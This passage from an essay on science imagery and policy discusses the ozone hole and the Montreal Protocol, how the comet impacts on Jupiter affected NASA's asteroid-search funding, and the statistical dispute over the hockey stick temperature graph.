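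The political scientist Karen Litfin thought that the hole affected the talks even though it was officially excluded from them. In *International Environmental Negotiations* (1997), Edward Parson summarizes her book *Ozone Discourses* (1994) as arguing that the available science allowed several interpretations with different consequences for policy, and that the hole made some of them more acceptable and others less.

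How fast CFC production would grow, for example, became central to the debate in 1986. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992) cites projections in which emissions growth of 2.5 per cent a year caused 90 per cent more harm to public health than growth of 1.2 per cent. Over the hundred years that the models covered, emissions would increase about twelvefold at the higher rate and a little more than threefold at the lower one. No measurement could show which rate was right, because it depended on what people would buy and build. In 1984 a delegate could call the higher figure alarmist and point to decades of steady ozone readings, but by 1987 all the delegates knew that the atmosphere had already changed far more than any model had predicted.

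Litfin's account is plausible but hard to test. Parson notes that she offers no specific rival hypothesis and accepts that her method cannot test competing hypotheses against each other. She also does not separate the effect of the image from the effect of the finding, since a delegate who had read only the figures in *Nature* would have had the same reason to distrust the models.

Grevsmühl and Briday (2023), in *Satellite images as tools of visual diplomacy*, make the stronger claim that the pictures themselves played a significant role. They trace how NASA's maps spread through newspapers and television from late 1985, and argue that the images "loomed large" for many of the people involved, even while negotiators claimed to ignore the hole. By July 1986 the *New York Times* was using the word "hole" in a headline. French television showed NASA's animations at least three times between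 October and December that year.

This shows that politicians and officials had probably seen the maps, but not that the maps changed their positions. According to Benedick, the European Community was the main opponent of strict limits. French viewers were watching the animations just as the talks began. Benedick recalls that the Americans came across an official Community instruction typed on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC manufacturer.

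Grevsmühl and Briday also cite research by Grundmann that found much more press coverage of ozone in the United States than in Germany from 1986 to 1990. This is consistent with the idea that publicity pushed governments to act, because the Americans wanted strict limits and the Europeans resisted them. But American newspapers had also published more about ozone from 1974 to 1977, before the hole was discovered, so the maps may only have widened an existing difference between the two countries.

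### Experts and manufacturers

Haas attributes the treaty mainly to what he calls an epistemic community, a network of experts who share an understanding of a problem and want similar policies. He interviewed more than thirty-five people in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, where the UN Environment Programme has its headquarters. He concluded that atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials gathered the evidence, took it to governments and companies, and sometimes gained control of decision-making channels. They had the most effect by influencing the United States and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, because other governments and firms then had to adapt.

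This explains why the American government had a policy ready when the talks opened, which neither the maps nor the hole can explain. It is less convincing as an account of scientific agreement. Litfin set out to apply Haas's theory but found that the experts did not agree as much as it required. She gave more credit to officials of modest rank who understood the science and chose how to present it to the negotiators.

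DuPont's change of position may be the best evidence that the hole affected the 1987 treaty. The company had promised in a full-page newspaper advertisement in 1975 to stop making CFCs if "reputable evidence" showed that they endangered health. In 1986 it signalled that it would no longer oppose international controls. Grundmann argues that the hole convinced DuPont, and that the earlier promise made it harder for the company to back out. If so, the hole influenced the talks by weakening the opposition to limits, even though the negotiators never discussed it.

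Companies also had commercial reasons to change sides. Falkner (2005) concludes that business support for regulation is a key ingredient of successful environmental treaties. A firm that can sell a substitute has less to fear from a ban, and may gain from one if the substitute is too expensive for smaller competitors to make. Parson's book about the treaty also stressed technical assessments and industry's options.

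Grevsmühl and Briday doubt that profit was the motive. They say the companies had made little progress on substitutes by the mid-1980s, and that even the biggest American ones opposed a binding treaty until the last months before Montreal. This is hard to reconcile with Grundmann's date of 1986, unless DuPont accepted international controls in principle while still resisting strict ones. The availability of substitutes probably explains the speed of the later phase-out better than it explains why countries signed in 1987.

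Congress put pressure on the other governments too. Haas notes that at a hearing in May 1987, Senator John Chafee asked Benedick whether his ozone bills had helped in the negotiations for a strong treaty, and Benedick said they had.

So much changed in the thirty months between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol that we cannot say how much any one change contributed to the protocol. Scientists reported the hole, NASA's maps of it circulated, about 150 researchers completed a three-volume assessment of the stratosphere, DuPont changed its position, and the American government settled on its own. The hole probably made a strong treaty easier to reach, but there is not nearly enough evidence to say that it produced the treaty.

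### Why the treaty got stricter

The connection is much clearer after 1987. Preliminary results from the research flights came out about two weeks after the signing. In March 1988 an international panel concluded that CFCs and related chemicals had caused the Antarctic loss. It also found small but significant losses over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan. Benedick, writing for the American Physical Society, called the Antarctic proof a "smoking gun" and said governments then moved quickly to strengthen the treaty.

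Calculations of how far to cut CFCs now took the hole into account. Chlorine in the stratosphere had roughly tripled from its natural level of about 0.6 parts per billion without any visible effect on Antarctic ozone, and the collapse began only when it passed 2 parts per billion. By the late 1980s it was about 3 and rising. If governments held it steady, the hole would open every spring indefinitely. To prevent that, they had to reduce chlorine by about a third, which a fifty per cent cut in CFCs could not do.

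In June 1990, 93 countries agreed in London to phase out CFCs. A fund to help poorer countries comply dates from the same meeting, according to Duke University's timeline of the treaty. Governments later extended the list of controlled chemicals from 8 to more than 90.

The stricter terms are therefore better evidence of the hole's influence than the original treaty, because negotiators openly used the hole to decide how far to cut. But they are weaker evidence of the image's influence, because the maps had been in the newspapers since 1985 and governments agreed to end CFC use only after scientists had established the cause. The panel's findings about the northern hemisphere also gave rich countries another reason to act, and industry was getting closer to having substitutes.

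Publicity may have affected the timing. In a study that Parson reviewed, Szell argues that advocates of strong controls repeatedly used periods of high public concern to speed up the talks and secure measures that their opponents could not undo once the concern had faded. Defending even the existing limits in public could also hurt those opponents politically. When Donald Hodel, President Reagan's Secretary of the Interior, proposed that people protect themselves with hats and sunglasses, newspapers mocked the idea as the "Ray-Ban plan".

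American politics in 1992 fits Szell's description. After a warning that an ozone hole might open over the northern hemisphere, the Senate voted 96 to 0 for faster action, and President George Bush moved the ban on CFCs forward from 2000 to the end of 1995. *The Hole Story* (1992), published in Reason, a libertarian magazine hostile to such rules, accused NASA and its allies of "jumping the gun" to win funding and to push Bush into attending that year's Earth Summit. It also cited a poll in which 94 per cent of Americans had heard about ozone loss. The prospect of a second "hole" was enough to produce a decision within months, but the phase-out was already law and scientists had settled the cause, so politicians only had to agree on a new date.

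Satellites still record an ozone hole every year, but NASA reports that global ozone levels have stopped declining and have been relatively stable since the mid-1990s.

### Blaming the hole for climate change

Many people who remember the ozone hole think that it causes global warming. *Is There a Hole in the Ozone Layer of Your Climate Change?* (Meira Cartea, 2016) tracks this belief through a series of Spanish surveys. According to the article's summary, eight in ten Spaniards hold it, but the surveys in the article found lower figures. In 2000, 59 per cent agreed that "climate change is a consequence of the hole in the ozone layer". In 2013, 71.1 per cent agreed, in door-to-door interviews with a representative sample of 1,300 adults (margin of error 2.7 percentage points).

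These figures include everyone who called the statement "completely" or "probably" true. Someone who had never thought about it could easily choose "probably", because the interviewer had just suggested the connection. The surveys therefore show that most Spaniards found the idea believable, but fewer may have firmly believed it.

The mistake is common elsewhere too. Gavin Schmidt (2005), in *Ozone depletion and global warming*, called it one of the most common confusions that climate scientists meet. The Open University, in teaching material on media coverage, notes that people name the ozone hole as a cause of climate change even though the news does not. The belief must therefore come at least partly from how people combine what they already know.

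Meira Cartea thinks that timing explains much of why people link the ozone hole to climate change. The hole was already famous when climate change became a public issue around 1990, and people tend to understand a new problem through one they already know. Both problems involve the sun and gases that people release into the air, so it seems natural to suppose that the hole warms the planet by letting in more sunshine. Many Spaniards also name cancer as the main health threat from climate change, an idea they seem to have carried over from the ozone story.

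The ozone hole and global warming are connected because CFCs are also greenhouse gases, which trap heat whether or not they destroy ozone. Meira Cartea calls their contribution to warming very limited compared with that of carbon dioxide, but later research suggests that it was substantial. According to Hakai Magazine, a study led by the climate scientist Michael Sigmond found that ozone-depleting substances caused 30 per cent of the rise in global temperature between 1955 and 2005. The Montreal Protocol therefore slowed global warming by cutting these gases and not, as people imagine, by closing a gap that let in heat.

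It is less clear how much harm the confusion does. People who blame the ozone hole for climate change may think avoiding spray cans helps the climate, when burning less coal, oil and gas would do far more. In a 2008 European survey that Pongiglione cites, 34 per cent of those who had taken no action on climate change said they wanted to act but did not know what to do. They were not asked whether they blamed the ozone hole, and Meira Cartea does not claim that the belief has much effect on how people respond.

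Some science communicators now try to replace the hole with another picture. NOAA's *Heat Trapping Blanket Reframe Card* (2023) advises speakers to compare carbon dioxide to a blanket around the Earth that thickens as people burn fossil fuels. It recommends the comparison partly because of the ozone misconception, since a hole suggests that extra heat is getting in, whereas a blanket keeps heat from getting out.

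## The 1994 comet scars on Jupiter and the search for dangerous asteroids

The ozone readings and the map made from them reached governments within months of each other, so it is hard to tell their effects apart. Separating the effect of the pictures from that of the measurements is easier for the comet that struck Jupiter in July 1994, because astronomers had already estimated how often such bodies hit the Earth and the pictures hardly changed that estimate.

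### A risk that nobody had seen

The danger comes from near-Earth objects (NEOs), the asteroids and comets whose orbits come close to Earth's. Astronomers worked out the rate of large impacts without witnessing one. They counted craters on the Moon, used the ages of rocks that Apollo astronauts brought back to calculate how fast the craters formed, and added telescope observations of bodies still in orbit. *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (Chapman, 1998) puts the rate for bodies more than 1 km across at one impact in about 100,000 years, or one chance in a thousand per century. A slightly larger body could throw up enough dust to dim the sun and ruin harvests around the world.

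Few people, if any, have died from an impact in recorded history, but the average toll over very long periods is similar to that of ordinary natural hazards. In *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, Sagan and Ostro (1994) assumed that a global catastrophe happens once in about 500,000 years and kills 1.5 billion people, mostly through hunger and disease. That is an average of 3,000 deaths a year. The world then had about 5.6 billion people, so each person had roughly a 1 in 27,000 chance of dying this way over a 70-year lifetime. In *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids*, his testimony to a House hearing, Chapman (1998) put an American's chance at 1 in 20,000. That is the same as the chance of dying in an airliner crash, and higher than that of dying in a flood or a tornado.

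These figures are rough. Sagan and Ostro called their death toll highly uncertain, and Chapman's history gives hundreds of deaths a year where they estimated thousands. Sagan and Ostro pointed out that smoking killed about 3 million people a year, a thousand times their average for impacts, so a critic who counted only deaths would spend the money elsewhere. They still thought a search was worthwhile because it was cheap, and they took seriously the argument that the end of civilisation is a different kind of loss.

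### Requests, reports and jokes

Scientists who wanted a search had been talking to Congress for five years when the comet hit. In 1989 a small asteroid passed the Earth, and NASA made headlines around the world by wrongly announcing that it would have struck if it had arrived six hours earlier. That year David Morrison, a NASA scientist who wrote a book on cosmic catastrophes with Chapman, briefed about 25 congressional staff. The American professional society of aerospace engineers also lobbied. In September 1990 the House science committee wrote in NASA's authorisation bill that it was "only prudent to assess the nature of the threat". It told NASA to study how to find NEOs faster, and how to deflect or destroy one on a collision course.

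Morrison chaired the NASA study on how to find dangerous asteroids. Its report, *The Spaceguard Survey* (1992), proposed a worldwide network of six telescopes with 2.5-metre mirrors, which would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run, but the network was never built. It would have found over 90 per cent of the asteroids larger than 1 km in two decades. At the existing rate of discovery, finding nearly all the large bodies would have taken more than a century.

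The study on deflection made the subject look suspicious. Its members met at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, and among the most prominent was Edward Teller, a champion of the "Star Wars" missile defence programme. They discussed neutron bombs and antimatter, and the organisers kept reporters out. Journalists wondered whether weapons scientists were looking for work after the Cold War. The *Wall Street Journal* ran the headline "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!" Sagan and Ostro raised the more serious objection that anyone who can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth can also steer one towards it.

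Chapman also blames what he calls the "giggle factor". Columnists mocked Vice President Dan Quayle when he expressed concern about impacts in a speech. People already had vivid images of the danger from novels written throughout the 1970s and from *Meteor*, a poor Hollywood film released in 1979, but these images were fictional and probably made the danger easier to laugh at.

NASA had its own reasons to be reluctant. Wesley Huntress, who became its head of space science, thought a search would compete with the basic research he preferred. According to Chapman, NASA printed very few copies of the two reports and issued no press release. It reportedly set aside $1.5 million in 1992 to improve existing searches, but less than $500,000 remained when it awarded the grants in 1993.

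Early that year Paul Slovic, the psychologist who had studied dread, found in a poll that only 25 per cent of the public had heard of the impact hazard. Most people therefore could not dread impacts, though they are as catastrophic and uncontrollable as any hazard on Slovic's lists. Respondents were fairly respectful of what scientists told them about the hazard, but wary of plans to do anything about it, especially military plans.

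### A week of impacts

Carolyn and Eugene Shoemaker and David Levy discovered the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 in March 1993. It was orbiting Jupiter, whose gravity had pulled it to pieces. Astronomers calculated that the pieces would hit Jupiter in July 1994, so observatories had about a year to prepare. By May 1994 the pieces formed a line about 1.1 million km long, three times the distance from the Earth to the Moon.

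Twenty-one fragments of the comet crashed into Jupiter from 16 to 22 July. They hit the side facing away from the Earth, so only the Galileo spacecraft, then on its way to Jupiter, could observe the impacts directly. Astronomers using telescopes on the ground saw the damage as the planet turned. NASA's *How Historic Jupiter Comet Impact Led to Planetary Defense* (2019) describes plumes that rose and collapsed onto the cloud tops, followed by dark scars where the fragments had gone in. Some of the scars were as large as the Earth. Heidi Hammel, who led the Hubble telescope's observations in visible light, had doubted that Hubble would see anything, because the comet was tiny compared with Jupiter.

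Unlike the ozone hole, the spots on Jupiter were visible to anyone with a small telescope. Everyone else could follow them on television and the World Wide Web, which was just becoming popular. NASA held at least one press conference a day about the Hubble pictures, and fragments kept hitting the planet, so newspapers had something new to report all week.

Eugene Shoemaker estimated that the comet's largest fragment hit Jupiter with the force of six million megatons of TNT. Scientific American's *The Comet That Battered Jupiter, and Shook Congress* compares this with about 25,000 megatons for all the world's nuclear weapons at their peak in 1974, which makes the impact 240 times as powerful. Campaigners later inflated the number in *An Open Letter to Congress on Near Earth Objects* (2003), which put the explosion at a billion megatons, more than 160 times Shoemaker's figure.

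### What the spots added to the evidence

Jupiter is a much bigger target than the Earth and has far stronger gravity, so Chapman says it takes at least a thousand times as many hits. If a body larger than 1 km strikes the Earth once in 100,000 years, one should strike Jupiter at least once a century. An impact in the 1990s was therefore no surprise to anyone who accepted this estimate, though a single event would also have fitted a rate several times higher or lower. The comet was also a poor guide to the danger to the Earth, because it had been orbiting Jupiter and most of that danger comes from asteroids. Sagan and Ostro thought comets made up at most a quarter of the serious hazard.

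Scientists cannot stage a large impact, so the collisions with Jupiter served as a natural experiment. They watched the debris spread through the planet's atmosphere and used their observations to improve their models of a collision with the Earth. This helped them estimate the damage from an impact, but did little to show how often one would happen.

The spots gave the public a first example of an impact to recall, which by the availability heuristic should make another seem more likely. Their size also helped, since anyone could imagine one covering the Earth. Chapman wrote that the crash turned the hazard from "a theoretical curiosity into a very distinct possibility" in people's minds. That is plausible, but he gave no later poll to compare with Slovic's.

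Evidence from 2023 does show strong public support for watching the sky. Six in ten Americans told the Pew Research Center that year that monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, according to an audit by the NASA Office of Inspector General, *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). By then people had also seen several films about impacts and videos of a real one, an 18-metre meteor that blew up over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 and injured more than 1,000 people.

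### The search plan that NASA advised against

In July 1994 the House science committee told NASA to catalogue within ten years, as far as practicable, all comets and asteroids larger than 1 km that cross the Earth's orbit, and asked for a plan. Chapman says the request came before the impacts had ended. *The Near-Earth Objects Survey Workgroup Report* (Shoemaker, Boyarchuk and colleagues, 1995), the plan NASA eventually produced, says the request reflected widespread public interest in the comet. This is the best evidence that the impacts influenced politicians.

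It is less clear that the pictures of the impacts prompted the committee's request for an asteroid search. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 4489--NASA Authorization Act, fiscal years 1995 and 1996* (1994), a printed record of the work on the bill, lists drafting sessions on 12, 13 and 20 July. If members added the request at one of the first two, they did so before anyone had seen a spot on Jupiter, and the forecast of a collision was enough. The committee also needed little persuading, and the comet gave it a good opportunity to act. Its chairman, George Brown, had been behind the 1990 language, and his aide Terry Dawson, who had drafted it, was still keeping the subject before Congress.

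NASA (1994) announced in August that Eugene Shoemaker would chair the planning committee and that Congress wanted the plan by 1 February 1995. Shoemaker had taken on too much after the crash, and the report came out months late. The committee recommended two new telescopes with mirrors of about 2 metres, supported by existing ones. Electronic detectors had improved so much since 1992 that the search had become far cheaper. The committee asked for $24 million over the first five years and about $3.5 million a year after that. It expected to find 60 to 70 per cent of the large NEOs within ten years and more than 90 per cent within fifteen.

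Chapman's history describes this as a ten-year programme costing about $60 million. The committee's figures come to about $42 million over ten years and $59 million over fifteen, and Chapman gave the fifteen-year figure in his testimony. Either way, the yearly cost was small for NASA.

NASA sent the report to Congress in August 1995 but advised against starting the survey because money was short. By then the spots were a year old and the public had lost interest. Republicans had taken control of the House, and Dawson had left. Congress held no hearing on the report. NASA's *U.S. Congressional Hearings and Statements* lists hearings on asteroids in March 1993 and May 1998, but none in between. NASA was spending about $1 million a year on searches, and the committee calculated that at this rate astronomers would have found only a quarter of the large NEOs after ten years. The Shoemakers said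 they had received nothing from NASA in the year they found the comet, although NASA later took public credit for the discovery.

### A false alarm and two films

Two bright comets, Hyakutake in 1996 and Hale-Bopp in 1997, revived some interest inside NASA. The agency adopted the goal of finding 90 per cent of the hazardous asteroids larger than 1 km within ten years, but added little money.

On 11 March 1998 Brian Marsden, who ran the Minor Planet Center, which collects the world's asteroid observations, announced that an asteroid about a mile wide might hit the Earth in 2028. EarthSky says he meant his message about the asteroid, 1997 XF11, only to get a small group of astronomers to make more observations. The news was on front pages almost at once. Many people took the "small" chance of a collision to mean more than one in a thousand. The next day other astronomers reported that the asteroid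 would miss. Chapman later told Congress that observations that could rule out an impact had been on the internet for two and a half months, but the few astronomers with funding for such work had not had time to study them.

The mistaken calculation got more attention than Shoemaker's careful report had. A House subcommittee held a hearing on 21 May 1998, when the film *Deep Impact* was in cinemas and *Armageddon* was due in July. Cherry (1998), in a NASA memorandum on the hearing, recorded that the chairman, Dana Rohrabacher, complained that NASA could find $50 million for the Vice President's plan to send pictures of the Earth into people's living rooms, but not a few million to look for asteroids. Carl Pilcher of NASA answered that it had doubled its search budget to $3 million. That implies an earlier budget of about $1.5 million, which agrees with Chapman's estimate of $1.4 million to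 $1.8 million.

NASA wrote in 2019 that Congress directed it in 1998 to find the large asteroids with the Hubble images of Jupiter "fresh in their minds". But the images were four years old by then, and no member mentions Jupiter in Cherry's summary of the hearing. The summary may be incomplete, but it suggests that the false alarm, the films and NASA's slow progress mattered more by that time. *Scientific American* presents the films as Hollywood's response to the comet. If so, Jupiter may have influenced Congress indirectly. But Chapman traced *Deep Impact* to a novel by Arthur C. Clarke, who had been writing about impacts since the 1970s.

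### Where the money came from

NASA's spending shows what politicians were willing to pay for, which their speeches may not show. The later figures in this table come from the 2025 audit; The Space Review's *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (2022), which reviews NASA's official history of the subject; and *You just saved NASA's budget*, a page by The Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration. None of the amounts is adjusted for inflation, and they do not all cover the same work.

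| Year | NASA's spending | What it paid for | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | About $1 million | Searches | Shoemaker and colleagues |
| About 1997 | $1.4–1.8 million | Searches | Chapman |
| 1998 | $3 million | Searches | Cherry |
| 2009 | Under $4 million | Searches | The Space Review |
| 2014 | $40 million | The NEO programme | The Space Review |
| 2022 | About $150 million | All planetary defence, including a test of deflection | The Space Review |
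| 2025 | $41 million | Searches, tracking and related studies | NASA Office of Inspector General |
| 2026 | $300 million | The NEO Surveyor space telescope alone | The Planetary Society |

Fifteen years after the comet hit Jupiter, NASA was still spending less than $4 million a year on the search for dangerous asteroids. *The Space Review* attributes the tenfold rise by 2014 to a change in human spaceflight policy. President Obama's administration cancelled a programme to return to the Moon and proposed sending astronauts to an asteroid instead. The mission never got far, but NASA kept the larger search budget.

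The NASA Office of Inspector General gives another reason. Its auditors say NASA expanded its search in response to a 2005 order from Congress to find 90 per cent of all NEOs at least 140 metres across by 2020. The timing favours the spaceflight explanation, since the budget had barely moved by 2009, four years after the order. The explosion over Chelyabinsk in February 2013 may also have helped to sustain the funding, though *The Space Review* does not mention it.

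The 2005 order probably matters more for spending today. NASA is building NEO Surveyor, an infrared telescope with an estimated cost of $1.6 billion, largely to meet that target. By April 2025, NASA had found only about 45 per cent of the 140-metre bodies. Auditors and members of Congress can point to a shortfall against a legal target every year, whereas interest in the spots on Jupiter had faded within about a year. The money is also temporary. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) shows planned spending on planetary defence falling from $346 million in 2027 to $81 million in 2028, the year by which the telescope should launch. The American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026) reports that a congressional committee proposed $283.7 million for the telescope in 2027 to keep the launch on schedule.

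### Was Jupiter a wake-up call?

NASA's 2019 account calls the impacts a "wake-up call". Landis, Johnson and Fast, in *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program* (2023), say more cautiously that the impacts gave "significant impetus that eventually led" to the programme. The two accounts are not independent, because Lindley Johnson, then NASA's planetary defence officer, co-wrote the second and is quoted in the first. But he was also in a good position to see what changed, since he had been trying before the crash to persuade his superiors in the Air Force to track NEOs. Once astronomers knew that the comet would hit Jupiter, his research became a major part of an Air Force study of what the service would need in space.

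The comet seems to have helped such people be heard. But the idea of a search, the list of telescopes and a House request all came before the comet, and NASA later turned down a cheaper plan than the one it had received in 1992. Chapman has an interest in stressing this neglect because he wanted more money for searches, but NASA's own budget figures support his account.

At the end of 2010, only about two years late, NASA reached its goal of finding 90 per cent of the NEOs larger than 1 km, despite small budgets. Better detectors and borrowed Air Force telescopes made much of this possible. In mid-1998 a single military-supported programme, LINEAR in New Mexico, was making more than half of the world's NEO discoveries.

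The task also turned out to be smaller than astronomers had thought. In the 1990s they estimated that there were about 2,000 NEOs larger than 1 km. The House Science Committee's *From Detection to Deflection* (2025), a hearing briefing, gives a maximum of 1,000, so searchers had to find about 900 instead of 1,800. Half as many large bodies should also mean about half as many deaths a year on average, other things being equal. The search therefore lowered the estimate of a risk that the pictures had made more alarming, and it showed that none of the large bodies found was on course to hit the Earth soon.

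### A percentage in place of a picture

Asteroid 2024 YR4, discovered in December 2024, became famous without any striking image. Telescopes showed it only as a point of light. It was between 53 and 67 metres across, too small to threaten civilisation but large enough to devastate part of a city. In January 2025 NASA's estimate of the chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032 passed 1 per cent. By 18 February the estimate had reached 3.1 per cent, the highest NASA had recorded for an asteroid of that size. By the end of the month it had fallen to 0.0004 per cent.

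The rise was a normal result of better measurement, though it looked like growing danger. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross the Earth's path somewhere on a line 1.27 million km long, with every point equally likely. The Earth is about 12,700 km wide, so it covers 1 per cent of the line. New observations shorten the line to 410,000 km. If the Earth is still on it, the chance of an impact rises to 3.1 per cent, although the asteroid has not changed course. Once further observations shorten the line so that it no longer includes the Earth, the chance falls almost to zero.

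Astronomers had also dropped the early estimate for 1997 XF11 after looking at more data, but in 1998 an informal message had set off the alarm. By 2025 NASA's rules required it to notify the White House, Congress and other parts of the government of any object more than 10 metres across with at least a 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. NASA also told the United Nations about 2024 YR4. Officials would therefore have received the estimate even if no newspaper had taken an interest.

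The House committee opened its briefing in May 2025 with the story of the asteroid 2024 YR4, but it is hard to find any effect of the asteroid on spending. NASA had already committed in 2022 to building the NEO Surveyor telescope, and the White House request for 2026 kept planetary defence at about $304 million while cutting planetary science as a whole by nearly a third. Congress then gave the telescope about $34 million more than the White House had requested. The asteroid may have contributed to that increase, but so may the telescope's schedule and the popularity of asteroid searches. Despite that popularity, NASA's planetary defence office had only one full-time civil servant in charge and one contractor to help in May 2025.

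In April 2029 Apophis, an asteroid larger than the Empire State Building, will pass within about 32,000 km of the Earth and be visible without a telescope. NASA's auditors urged the agency to use the occasion to win support for planetary defence. The 2026 budget request proposed cancelling the spacecraft that NASA had planned to send to the asteroid.

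## The hockey stick graph and the fight over it

Astronomers could find out whether asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth by continuing to watch it, but climatologists can't go back and measure the temperature in the year 1000. They have to estimate it from traces that the weather left behind. The most famous of these estimates is the "hockey stick", a graph of temperatures over the past thousand years by three researchers at American universities.

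### From tree rings to temperatures

Thermometers have covered much of the world for only about 150 years. To estimate earlier temperatures, scientists use proxy records, which are natural evidence such as tree rings, corals and ice cores. In 1998 Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes combined several hundred such records, most of them from trees, to estimate the average temperature of the Northern Hemisphere back to 1400. A year later, *Northern Hemisphere Temperatures During the Past Millennium* (Mann, Bradley and Hughes, 1999) extended the estimate back to 1000.

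Dozens of tree-ring series from one region largely repeat each other and would outweigh a single ice core from elsewhere, so the team first replaced them with a few principal components. A principal component is a weighted average of many series, with weights chosen to capture as much of their variation as possible in one line. For the curve back to 1000, the team reduced 28 North American tree-ring series to three components. Adding nine series from other places gave 12 indicators, compared with more than 100 for recent centuries.

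Next they calibrated the indicators against thermometer readings from 1902 to 1980. If tree rings in a region were 10 per cent wider in years that were 0.2°C warmer, then a ring from 1300 that is 5 per cent narrower than usual suggests that the year was about 0.1°C cooler than usual. The real calculation matched many indicators to global temperature patterns, but it too assumed that trees responded to warmth in 1300 as they did in the twentieth century.

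The team tested the result on temperatures from 1854 to 1901, which they had kept out of the calibration. The twelve indicators accounted for 34 per cent of the variation in those years, while the larger set of records going back to 1400 had accounted for 51 per cent.

The team calculated a range of uncertainty from the variation that the calibration could not explain, and drew it as a shaded band around the line. The band widens towards the left of the graph because fewer records go back that far. According to Scientific American's *Behind the Hockey Stick*, a 2005 profile of Mann, nobody had put error bars on such a curve before. The team also added thermometer readings up to 1998 as a dotted line. Their reconstruction stops in 1980, so the highest part of the graph comes from thermometers alone. The Halley Bay ozone graph, by contrast, used one type of instrument throughout.

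The line falls by about 0.02°C a century from 1000 to 1850, then climbs. The decade from 1989 to 1998 was 0.45°C above the 1902–1980 average, while the warmest decade before the twentieth century, 1166 to 1175, was 0.11°C above it. Mann and colleagues concluded that the 1990s were "likely" the warmest decade in at least a thousand years, and 1998 the warmest year, but cautioned that they could not draw definite conclusions about the period before 1400. The eleventh and twelfth centuries as a whole came within one standard error of the twentieth.

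### The name and the summary for governments

Jerry Mahlman, a climatologist who ran a US government climate-modelling laboratory in Princeton, usually gets credit for the name. An ice hockey stick has a long straight shaft and a short blade that turns up at the end, so people who hear the name can sketch the graph.

The sketch would have no shaded band, because a hockey stick has a definite edge. It would also have a straighter shaft than the real curve, which slopes and wobbles, and it would join the thermometer readings to the tree rings as if they were one kind of evidence. Bradley seems to have minded that these details were lost. On a slide in UCAR's *Paleoclimate Reconstructions*, he calls the graph "infamous" and asks the audience to notice the paper's title, which ends with "Inferences, Uncertainties, and Limitations".

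The graph became famous through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. Its third report, in 2001, included a version of the curve, as did the Summary for Policymakers, the short document that governments approve line by line. In the summary, the curve was the lower half of the first figure, below the thermometer record of the past 140 years. The IPCC kept the shaded band and repeated that the 1990s were "likely" the warmest decade of the millennium in the Northern Hemisphere, defining "likely" as a chance of 66 to 90 per cent.

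*Scientific American* wrote that this prominent place made the graph both an icon and "a bull's-eye". Mann had also helped write one of the report's chapters, which later made it easier for critics to say that scientists were promoting their own work.

John Houghton, who led the IPCC's scientific working group, posed in front of a large copy of the graph. The photograph appears in *The Significance of the Hockey Stick*, a Climate Audit post by Stephen McIntyre, a semi-retired mining consultant who became the graph's most persistent critic. Below the post, a reader recalls that lecturers on energy used the graph as shorthand for climate change whenever they wanted something the audience would recognise. McIntyre pointed out that the IPCC's 1990 report had contained a very different graph, with a warm period in the Middle Ages, and said nobody could have persuaded the public to support climate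 action with that one. But the older graph was a rough sketch based largely on estimates for central England, so it was much weaker evidence about the whole hemisphere.

### Being effective and being honest

In 1989, ten years before the hockey stick, the climatologist Stephen Schneider told the magazine *Discover* why scientists are tempted to leave out their doubts. He said scientists were bound to tell the whole truth, with all the caveats, but also wanted to make the world safer. To do that, he argued, they needed public support and press coverage, which meant offering scary scenarios, making simple statements and saying little about their doubts. Each scientist, he said, had to decide "what the right balance is between being effective and being honest".

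Critics have quoted the passage ever since as a confession that climate scientists exaggerate. They often omit the next sentence, "I hope that means being both." After the economist Julian Simon quoted him this way, Schneider explained in a 1996 American Physical Society newsletter that he had been describing a dilemma and had not recommended exaggeration. He advised using metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and setting out the details at length in articles and books.

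Mann and colleagues followed much of this advice. They wrote about their doubts at length, and both they and the IPCC showed the uncertainty on the graph as a shaded band. The name "hockey stick" conveyed only the urgency, and people could repeat it without having seen the band. A scientist can therefore publish every caveat and still have the graph become an icon without them, especially when other people choose its name and where to print it.

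### Hockey sticks from random numbers

McIntyre became interested in the graph because he had seen its shape before, from people trying to raise money. "It looked like a promotion to me," he wrote. In 2003 he and the economist Ross McKitrick published a critique in the journal *Energy & Environment*. Turner (2011) writes in *Scientific Ethos and Climate Science Controversy* that many climate scientists dismissed the critique because they thought the journal was friendly to sceptics. But in 2004 Mann and his co-authors published a correction to the description of their data and methods, and the critics' next paper appeared in *Geophysical Research Letters*, which had also published the 1999 curve.

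That paper, McIntyre and McKitrick (2005), *Hockey sticks, principal components, and spurious significance*, criticised a step that Mann and colleagues had not described in 1998. Researchers normally centre each series before calculating principal components, which means subtracting its average over the whole period so that it varies around zero. Mann and colleagues instead subtracted the average for the calibration period, 1902 to 1980.

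Their choice matters because the calculation gives most weight to the series whose values are furthest from zero, measured by the sum of their squares. For example, two series might each have ten values, with the last two in the calibration period. Series A alternates between 1 and −1. Series B is 0 for the first eight values and 2 for the last two, so its graph is shaped like a hockey stick.

| Average subtracted from each series | Sum of squares, series A | Sum of squares, series B |
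|---|---|---|
| All ten values | 10 | 6.4 |
| The last two values only | 10 | 32 |

With normal centring, series A varies more and becomes the leading component. With the other method, the shaft of series B sits at −2, so B appears to vary more than three times as much as A and becomes the leading component instead, from the same data. (The example leaves out a scaling step that Mann and colleagues also used.) If a series fell at the end, its apparent variation would increase just as much, and the later calibration would flip it so that it rose instead.

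McIntyre and McKitrick then tried the method on 10,000 sets of 70 random series, which had no trend but drifted from year to year as real tree rings do. They counted a set's leading component as a hockey stick if its average for 1902 to 1980 was at least one standard deviation away from its average for the whole period. Hockey sticks appeared in 15.3 per cent of the sets with normal centring and in more than 99 per cent with the Mann team's method.

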